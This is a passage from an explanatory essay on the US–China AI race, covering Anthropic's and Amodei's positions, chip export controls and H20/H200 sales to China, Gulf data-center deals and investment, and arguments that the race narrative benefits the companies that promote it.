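Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. He prefers the second because acceleration leaves less time to be careful, while a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety. He warned that holding an adversary back "may be futile", and he expects that "some amount of acceleration" will be necessary. Neither he nor Anthropic says how much, so a lab could cite his view to justify almost any increase in speed. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, takes the entente's "scaling quickly" to mean racing to AGI, and objects that nobody yet knows how to control what the winner would build.

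Amodei supports supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democracies for all defense uses "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. The magazine Current Affairs calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and objects to strengthening the American military under its present commander. But Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the most worrying threat after the Chinese Communist Party, and admits that safeguards are eroding in some of them. Aschenbrenner wants companies to build their largest computing clusters in the United States and not in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

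The case mainly requires action from governments, since only they can impose export controls. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Amodei agreed that American safety laws could let China jump ahead, and he offered export controls as the way to pass such laws without falling behind. The laws would apply equally to every American lab. A company that holds his view therefore has reason to support both the controls and the laws. The policies Anthropic has requested from Washington would also help its business by hampering its Chinese competitors and helping it sell abroad, while chipmakers such as Nvidia would lose sales to China.

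Like those who favor spreading American technology, Anthropic hopes the world will run on American AI, but it wants to keep the best chips from China. Amodei compares selling chips to China as a way to spread American technology with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

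## The case for spreading American AI abroad: chip sales and Gulf data centers

David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, hope to beat China partly by selling it chips, which Amodei compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to Transformer, Sacks thinks the AI race will be won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and cloud computing to models.

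Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar argument to the Senate in May 2025. He testified that whether the United States or China wins will depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. He cited 5G, where the Chinese company Huawei sold its networks early and proved hard to displace.

### How selling is supposed to win

Governments everywhere want AI, and supporters of spreading American AI abroad expect those that can't buy American chips to buy Chinese ones. The money from those sales would then fund Huawei's next chip instead of Nvidia's.

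Huang's part of the argument concerns programmers, most of whom write AI software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's programming platform. Moving that software to another maker's chips takes work. If a country fills its data centers with Huawei chips, its programmers have a reason to do that work, and the tools they write make Huawei's chips easier for other countries to use. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

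These benefits take years to arrive, so the view suits people who don't expect a decisive AI system soon. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The country that supplies AI for the next 20 years gains a great deal if the technology spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did. But the loyalty of foreign programmers in 2035 matters much less if Amodei is right that the critical period comes before 2030.

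### Two answers on chips for China

Anthropic also wants Washington to support exports of American AI to countries other than China, but the two camps disagree about selling chips to China. In July 2026 Amodei asked for a ban on selling powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies, Hindustan Times reports. He argued that without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few chips itself. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own chips.

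Both sides could be right about the effects, since selling chips to China would help its labs now, while withholding them would help its chipmakers later. Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI becomes decisive and whether American sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking.

Sacks's position has a weakness, because China's government decides how many American chips enter the country. It can let in enough to relieve a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then get the computing power without the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales.

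The sales also leave fewer chips for American companies, which are short of them too, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so other customers, usually American ones, would buy the chips that don't go to China. 80,000 Hours also finds it odd that Sacks said "every month counts" in the race while pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

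*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, makes the opposite case. It estimates that the controls cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which companies could have spent on research, and adds the cost of China's retaliatory limits on rare earths. It also says that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. The essay treats DeepSeek's models and Huawei's progress as signs that the controls can't stop China from keeping pace. But the controls could still have slowed China, and nobody knows how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unlimited chips.

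### The H20 and the H200

After the US export controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell in China. One of them, the H20, was useful mainly for inference, or running a trained model to answer questions. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025. According to the Cairo Review, supporters of the controls saw inference as the last hardware bottleneck because reasoning models and agents depend on it.

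The administration reversed itself in July, after Huang lobbied the president. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". Beijing saw that dependence as a danger, and its regulators discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20. They also summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the chip, which the company denied.

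In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that took effect in January. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent U.S. laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening rules. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

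Half the American volume would have been an enormous number of chips, but Beijing kept the trade small. It began admitting H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, one application at a time. Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Kessler had told a House committee in July that the quantity was "trivial".

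On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to Chinese customers in the previous quarter.

Huang had lost his post the week before. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, his ouster followed reports of several affairs, one of them with a woman whom the US government is investigating for possibly aiding Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. Beijing denies having tried to spy on him. The affair is a reason to re-examine his lobbying, but Sacks, Lutnick and Smith made similar arguments, and whether those arguments are sound doesn't depend on Huang's conduct.

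The H200 episode counts against the claim that sales would make China dependent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. Defenders of the sales can reply that years of controls had taught Beijing to distrust American supply. That may be true, but by 2026 the chance to make China dependent had passed. The episode also weakens the claim that American chipmakers need Chinese revenue. Kress said on the same call that unmet demand for Nvidia's newest chips was so large that new limits on foreign data centers would not affect total revenue, though the investment bank Jefferies had forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year.

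### Data centers in the Gulf

Microsoft made the first of the large Gulf deals in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Smith joined the board of G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft later said it would spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. By late 2025 it had American licenses to ship chips there with the combined computing power of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s.

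The largest plans date from Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had just founded Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 of its newest, and the chipmaker AMD announced a joint plan with Humain worth up to $10 billion.

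Two days later Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a data center campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to draw up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. One GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such project outside the United States. G42 is leading the construction. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster it is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

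In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centers of Stargate, OpenAI's joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Washington moved more slowly, authorizing G42 and Humain in November 2025 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

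In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the remaining paperwork for exporting advanced chips to the UAE. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists who can now receive the chips there without a license, including Emirati government agencies, the armed forces, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI are among the eight. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027, after which they must qualify as American companies or apply again.

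The Commerce Department's reasons for easing exports to the UAE were mostly about Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. The department also mentioned trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The connection to China was the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. Competition with China may have led Washington to allow AI exports to the Gulf in the first place, but it was not the main reason Washington gave for easing them further.

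Much less has been built than the announcements suggest. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4% of the planned campus, are due to start running in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes them as almost finished and quotes an executive of a state-owned AI company who says that work "never stopped" during the war. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion article from late October, said it was unclear how far the work had come and that everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned. At full load, that gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centers now in the UAE.

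Humain plans more than 6 GW of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia and says it is on schedule, but in September it was still trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, has no general exemption from chip licenses.

### Gulf money and Amodei's memo

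The Gulf governments also own shares in the companies that may use their data centers. The most prominent investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun. G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded it in 2024.

| Company | Gulf investors | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Funding round of October 2024; MGX also became one of Stargate's first investors in January 2025 |
| xAI | MGX and funds from Qatar, Oman and Saudi Arabia; Humain | Funding round of December 2024; $3 billion from Humain in early 2026 |
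| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority; MGX | Funding round of September 2025; MGX was among the lead investors in a $30 billion round in February 2026 |

Anthropic was slower than the other labs to accept Gulf money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company linked to Mubadala still bought a large part of the stake. Amodei also opposed large training clusters in the Middle East.

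In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich "dictators" and called it "a real downside". But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be substantially harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

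Amodei treated investment differently from computing power. He still objected to giving authoritarian governments control of AI's supply chain, which they could use for military dominance or to put pressure on democracies, but he thought a financial stake was less dangerous. The one risk he saw in it was that investors who might join the next round would have some "soft power" over the company. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for any. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and answered that a company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what its competitors do.

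Anthropic's spokesman told WIRED that the company still wanted to keep the supply chain for frontier AI in the United States, but also thought the Middle East should share in AI's benefits and business. Anthropic's absence from the July 2026 list of American companies that can bring advanced chips into the UAE without a license is consistent with that position, although there may be other reasons for it.

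The memo resembles the spread view more than Amodei might like. He was unwilling to leave Gulf money to his competitors, much as Sacks is unwilling to leave Gulf customers to Huawei. Amodei had better evidence for his version, because OpenAI and xAI had already taken the money. But that also shows the money was going to American labs with or without Anthropic. Taking it improved Anthropic's position against OpenAI and xAI, but its effect on the American lead over China is much harder to see. Anthropic could claim such an effect only if a strong Anthropic made the United States safer or faster than Anthropic's rivals would with the same capital.

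### Was there a Chinese offer?

Defenders of the Gulf deals say that the region would have turned to China if the United States had refused them. G42's history gives this prediction some support, since the company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides".

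China could not offer nearly as many chips as the United States in 2025. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would stay in China. The UAE's preliminary agreement with the United States covered 500,000 better chips every year. According to a July Bloomberg report, Huawei was offering buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia chips in the low thousands and had not closed a sale. Without American chips, Abu Dhabi would most likely have built a far smaller campus or waited.

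The argument is stronger for the 2030s. Huawei may eventually have chips to spare, and a country that already runs on Nvidia's would find them less attractive. But Washington could have kept the UAE as a customer without approving a 5 GW campus, by selling it enough chips for its own needs. The full campus is far larger than a country of about ten million people requires, and the organizers justified its size by promising to serve nearly half the world's population.

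Peng's remark also shows that American controls were a major reason G42 gave up Chinese suppliers, because it feared losing access to American ones. Selling to everyone unconditionally would have removed that fear. The July 2026 rule removes part of that fear for Emirati government agencies, which no longer need a license for each purchase, although Washington can change the rule again. G42's approval expires after 270 days, which gives Washington a regular occasion to check G42's conduct.

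Chips are only one layer of the AI stack. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that ran on chips from the American company Cerebras but was built on Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. By Sacks's definition of the stack, the Gulf is therefore partly using China's. Developers can use open weights without a contract with the company that made them, so the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China does little to keep Chinese models out.

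### Who controls the chips

Sacks played down the danger of smuggling in 2025, pointing out that the newest chips come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh around two tons, so an inspector can visit a data center and count them. Counting racks guards well against theft, but a customer in Beijing can rent the chips without moving them.

Until November 2026, American rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. 80,000 Hours describes ByteDance using a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. American restrictions on a Gulf data center therefore depended on the conditions of its deal or license.

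A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, well under 1% of what a 200-megawatt site can hold. The rule also covers chips already in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The owner of a foreign data center needs American authorization if it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks who its customers are.

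In announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, repeated the goal of promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes, so the rule does not reject the spread view. But it makes sales in Southeast Asia harder. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, out of concern that chips sent there might end up in China. American companies that build in those countries can avoid the requirements if their exporters report the shipments.

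Rules of this kind bind a data center's owner only as long as its government cooperates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that a host government could in principle seize the data centers on its territory and use the AI inside them. He was less worried about this than about China, because having many chips doesn't give a country the ability to build the best models. Washington could respond to a seizure by cutting off new chips, repairs and software updates, but the seized chips would keep working for some time. The Emirati official who would presumably advise on a seizure is also behind G42 and MGX.

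### Drones over the data centers

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported the damage, and in September Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted. There are no comparable reports of damage to Stargate UAE.

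In March Iran's Revolutionary Guards also declared regional sites connected to 18 American technology and AI companies legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, warned that AI facilities could become targets if the fighting resumed.

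The UAE has responded by redesigning the campus. Four people told Reuters that it would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country, and officials are considering underground buildings, interceptors and blast-resistant concrete. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. According to The National, each additional site needs its own grid connection and backup power, and splitting up a cluster can slow large training runs. The changes therefore reduce some of the cost and speed advantages that made the Gulf attractive.

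The attacks matter for the argument about China because computing power adds to an American lead only if American companies can rely on it. A data center that Iran can damage with a drone is a poor place for a lab's most important training runs. The risk matters less for serving customers in the region, since a company can move that work elsewhere when a site goes down, though service will be slower.

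### Strengthening autocracies

Critics also object to who gains power from the deals. In May 2025, OpenAI presented its program for partner countries as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions. The first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American officials considered the messaging app ToTok a spying tool for the Emirati government. The app's makers denied this. According to the Associated Press, G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder.

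Amodei's fear that AI will let autocrats repress people without needing other people to do it applies to the new agreements, which bring American AI closer to the Emirati state. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and Abu Dhabi investment bodies agreed with OpenAI to use its technology in areas that include public administration. Using AI to schedule oil wells or process permits is not sinister in itself, but a government that learns to run its offices on AI will find it easier to build a system for finding dissidents.

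Smith and Sacks reply that these governments will get AI anyway and that American suppliers can at least attach conditions. The first point is convincing for surveillance. Monitoring a population takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and free Chinese models are good enough for much of it, so refusing to build the campus would not have protected Emirati dissidents.

The second half of the argument depends on the suppliers using their influence. The published conditions concern China, diversion and investment in the United States, and the July 2026 exemption allows shipments to the UAE's defense ministry and armed forces without a license for each one. An American company could still set terms of use for its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for all customers. Enforcing those terms would be harder against a government that also hosts the company's data centers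 and owns shares in it, because the company would have more to lose the more it relied on Gulf computing power and capital. Amodei's warning about soft power describes this difficulty.

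## The case that the race story serves those who tell it

Amodei, Sacks and Huang disagree about how to beat China, but all three describe a contest that America has to win. The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that describing AI this way carries risks of its own. They accepted that the talk had some basis in fact, because research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But they feared that both the talk and an actual race would encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

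By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached the harsher conclusion that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He makes this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an essay that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that people promote the strong versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. He does see a race to AGI, but among companies, most of them American.

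This is an objection to premise 2, about what China's government wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh leaves premise 3 open, since he thinks AI could plausibly let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. In his view, that possibility makes the race story more dangerous, because it is reckless to persuade a second country to race for an advantage that might be permanent.

### Contracts, subsidies and lighter rules

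Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that many prominent promoters of the race story benefit from it through investments, looser regulation and influence. He developed the point with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 preprint. It traces how technology companies have used the story since 2017 to seek policies as different as export controls, military partnerships and deregulation. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on the preprint, compares what executives said in hearings, advertisements and essays with the contracts, appointments and funding they received.

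Some companies whose leaders warn of a race with China have military contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI, and that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare would win. Scale had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. The chief executive of Palantir, a software company, says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do, and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

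These facts show that the race story and the money went together, but they are weaker evidence of which came first. Scale's deal dates from 2022 and Wang testified in July 2023, so his testimony can't have won it. The testimony may have helped with later contracts, but by then the Pentagon already wanted what Scale was selling.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has better evidence that companies use China opportunistically, drawn from disputes that had little to do with AI. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills in the House. Twelve former defense officials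 then signed a letter making a similar case. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

AI Now also noted that Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and building up its own data protection law, although the companies had argued that American firms would face limits that Chinese firms did not. These laws undermine the idea that each American rule gives China an advantage, though AI Now doesn't claim that they are adequate or well enforced.

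The possible rewards have grown since then. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it can bring them patronage from other governments as well as their own. Stargate UAE is an example of such patronage.

The story also appears in testimony about regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often presented competition between countries as a reason for restraint in regulating AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for instance, asked for "precision regulation" that would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. An analysis of testimony can't establish whether it changed any senator's position.

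In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues against what he calls "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win in AI. He thinks dropping them would not deliver the security its supporters want. Leads don't last, he argues, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. He adds that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Without rules, he expects AI to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with AGI they can't control. Most of his argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

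A lead that vanishes in about a year is a poor reason to give up safety rules permanently, but Abiri's figures also support premise 1, that Chinese developers are close. His claim about innovation is weaker than it sounds because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on it concerns environmental rules. Still, the structure of his argument is sound. If deregulation would make the United States less safe, it is a bad policy even if everyone who supports it is sincere. He uses self-interest only to explain why the belief survives, saying that companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

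### The missile gap

Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The best-known American case is the missile gap.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after deploying their first ones, and 500 within two or three years. The columnist Joseph Alsop warned in 1958 that they would have 1,000 by 1961, against 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this missile gap in 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had satellite photographs, and they cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the true number at about four, while the United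 States had several dozen.

Some of those who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. The Air Force wanted more missiles and produced the highest estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, one of the most outspoken people on the subject, got some of his figures from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile.

But analysts with nothing to sell also got the number of Soviet missiles wrong. They had few photographs of Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. So the missile gap was an honest error, and people who stood to gain from it amplified it. Someone who dismissed it in 1958 because Convair would profit would have been right for a bad reason, since Convair would have profited from a real gap too. Disproving the gap took more photographs of Soviet territory.

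Claims about AI models are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were. Researchers can download and test many Chinese models, whereas no journalist in 1958 could count Soviet launchers. Beijing's intentions and its stock of chips are harder to observe, so interested parties have the most room to exaggerate about those. The closest parallel to the missile gap is Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", because he was describing a hidden foreign program and wanted public money to answer it. The comparison fits less well today, when most AI companies say that the United States is ahead and could lose its lead.

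### A race that talk could start

Ó hÉigeartaigh's greatest fear is that the fiction of a race will come true. In this scenario, American leaders announce that they are racing for permanent dominance, and Chinese officials who had thought of AI mainly as a tool for economic growth have to ask what happens if the Americans are right. They spend more on the most advanced systems and develop them more secretly, and Americans then cite this as proof that China was racing all along. Rendall and colleagues share this fear.

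There is a little direct evidence for the first steps. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that this line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes the effect that critics predict.

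Something similar happens in Washington. At a 2026 panel with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules. In response, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

The later history of the missile gap supports the fear. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so many if it had known what the Soviets were planning, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The Soviets also had other reasons, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

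According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, supporters of racing usually answer that China would race whatever the United States did, so there is nothing to lose by racing and little to gain from diplomacy. If they are right, the story can't cause the race. But their claim requires a near-certainty about China that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find implausible.

Amadori and colleagues point to signs of growing official interest in China, including a state investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics and warnings to leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Both camps can cite these signs, which might show an ambition that Beijing would have had anyway or a response to American behavior. Even if they are a response, American speeches may have had little to do with it, since Beijing would surely have noticed the chip controls of October 2022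 without any talk of a race. The effect of the race story is therefore hard to separate from that of the policies people used it to defend.

Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that, whoever started the race, there is a danger that leaders disagree about what is at stake. Some may believe that the winner will gain lasting superiority over every other country, while others see a contest over an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had disagreed as much about what a nuclear weapon could do.

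### From benefit to pretext

Critics can show that companies benefit from the race story, but this does not establish that the story is a pretext or that it is false. Vaccine makers profit when people fear influenza, and influenza is still dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat.

At an event in September 2025, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but saw an opportunity to get American technology "out into the world". Both positions suited the speaker's business, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese labs and AMD sells chips. Readers who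 disbelieve anyone who profits from a claim would have to dismiss both speakers, although at least one of them may well be right about chip sales.

The same rule would count against the critics. Abiri teaches at Peking University. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funded two of the research centers that shaped Biden's export controls under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. Neither fact refutes anything they wrote, and Transformer's article criticizes the policy its funder's money helped to shape.

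People without an obvious stake also believe in the race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Harvard scholar Graham Allison calls AI the forefront of the fiercest great-power rivalry in history. An essay in The Cairo Review rejects the winner-takes-all view but says policymakers and most think tanks have adopted it.

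Critics can reply that this agreement is not independent. Eric Schmidt chaired the 2021 national commission on AI, and after it closed he founded a private organization with the same goals and some of the same leadership. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. These ties help explain how the idea spread, but companies in the industry wanted different things. The chip controls that came out of this network cost Nvidia sales, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. Some companies that tell the race story also ask for rules that would bind them, which is hard to explain if the story is only a way to avoid rules.

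Abiri cites another explanation, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who argued that common biases in judgment tilt leaders toward hawkish choices. If so, officials would find the race story persuasive even if no company lobbied for it.

A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Intelligence officials had to rely on Altman's word for the claim he made to them in 2017, and they were right to discount it. When a company says Chinese models are six months behind and publishes the test results, critics can check the results, which is more useful than examining the company's motives.

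### Evidence that the argument moved a decision

Marc Andreessen's claim that officials drop their support for regulation when he mentions China is the closest thing to direct testimony that the argument sways officials, but as an investor he has reasons to exaggerate his influence. To show that the argument changed a government's decision, critics would need to know what officials intended before they heard it, what they did afterward, and what else changed in between. Memos and early drafts would help most. Cases in which the argument failed also matter. Biden's July 2021 order on competition, for example, rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to counter foreign ones, although the antitrust bills that companies were fighting never became law.

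Nvidia's H20 chip shows how hard this is even in a promising case. In July 2025, the Trump administration let sales to China resume and published its AI Action Plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". Yet Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that many of Washington's national security experts objected to the sales. Both the ban and its reversal were justified as ways to beat China. Rivalry with China was constant, so it can't explain why the policy changed. Huang's version of the argument may have persuaded Trump, but Washington was also negotiating with Beijing over trade and rare earths. A record of what Huang told the president, or an official reassessment of Huawei between the ban and its reversal, would help decide between these explanations.

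The best evidence of why a company made a decision is what its leaders wrote to each other before they had to defend it in public. If China appears in the announcement but not in those documents, it was probably not the reason. Outsiders have seen few such documents. One is Amodei's memo on Gulf investment, in which he based his case on Anthropic's need for capital.

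## The case for spending the lead on safety

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, who had argued for two years that democracies must stay ahead of China, asked the AI industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible if, as he had argued in 2025, a lead gives the leader time to spend on safety. A country level with its rival has no such time. On this view the rivalry is real, but a lead is valuable mainly because it lets the leader be careful.

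Aschenbrenner had made a similar case in 2024. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" parts of that lead to get safety right, by putting extra work into alignment once AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. Amodei thinks this speedup has started.

### What changed Amodei's mind

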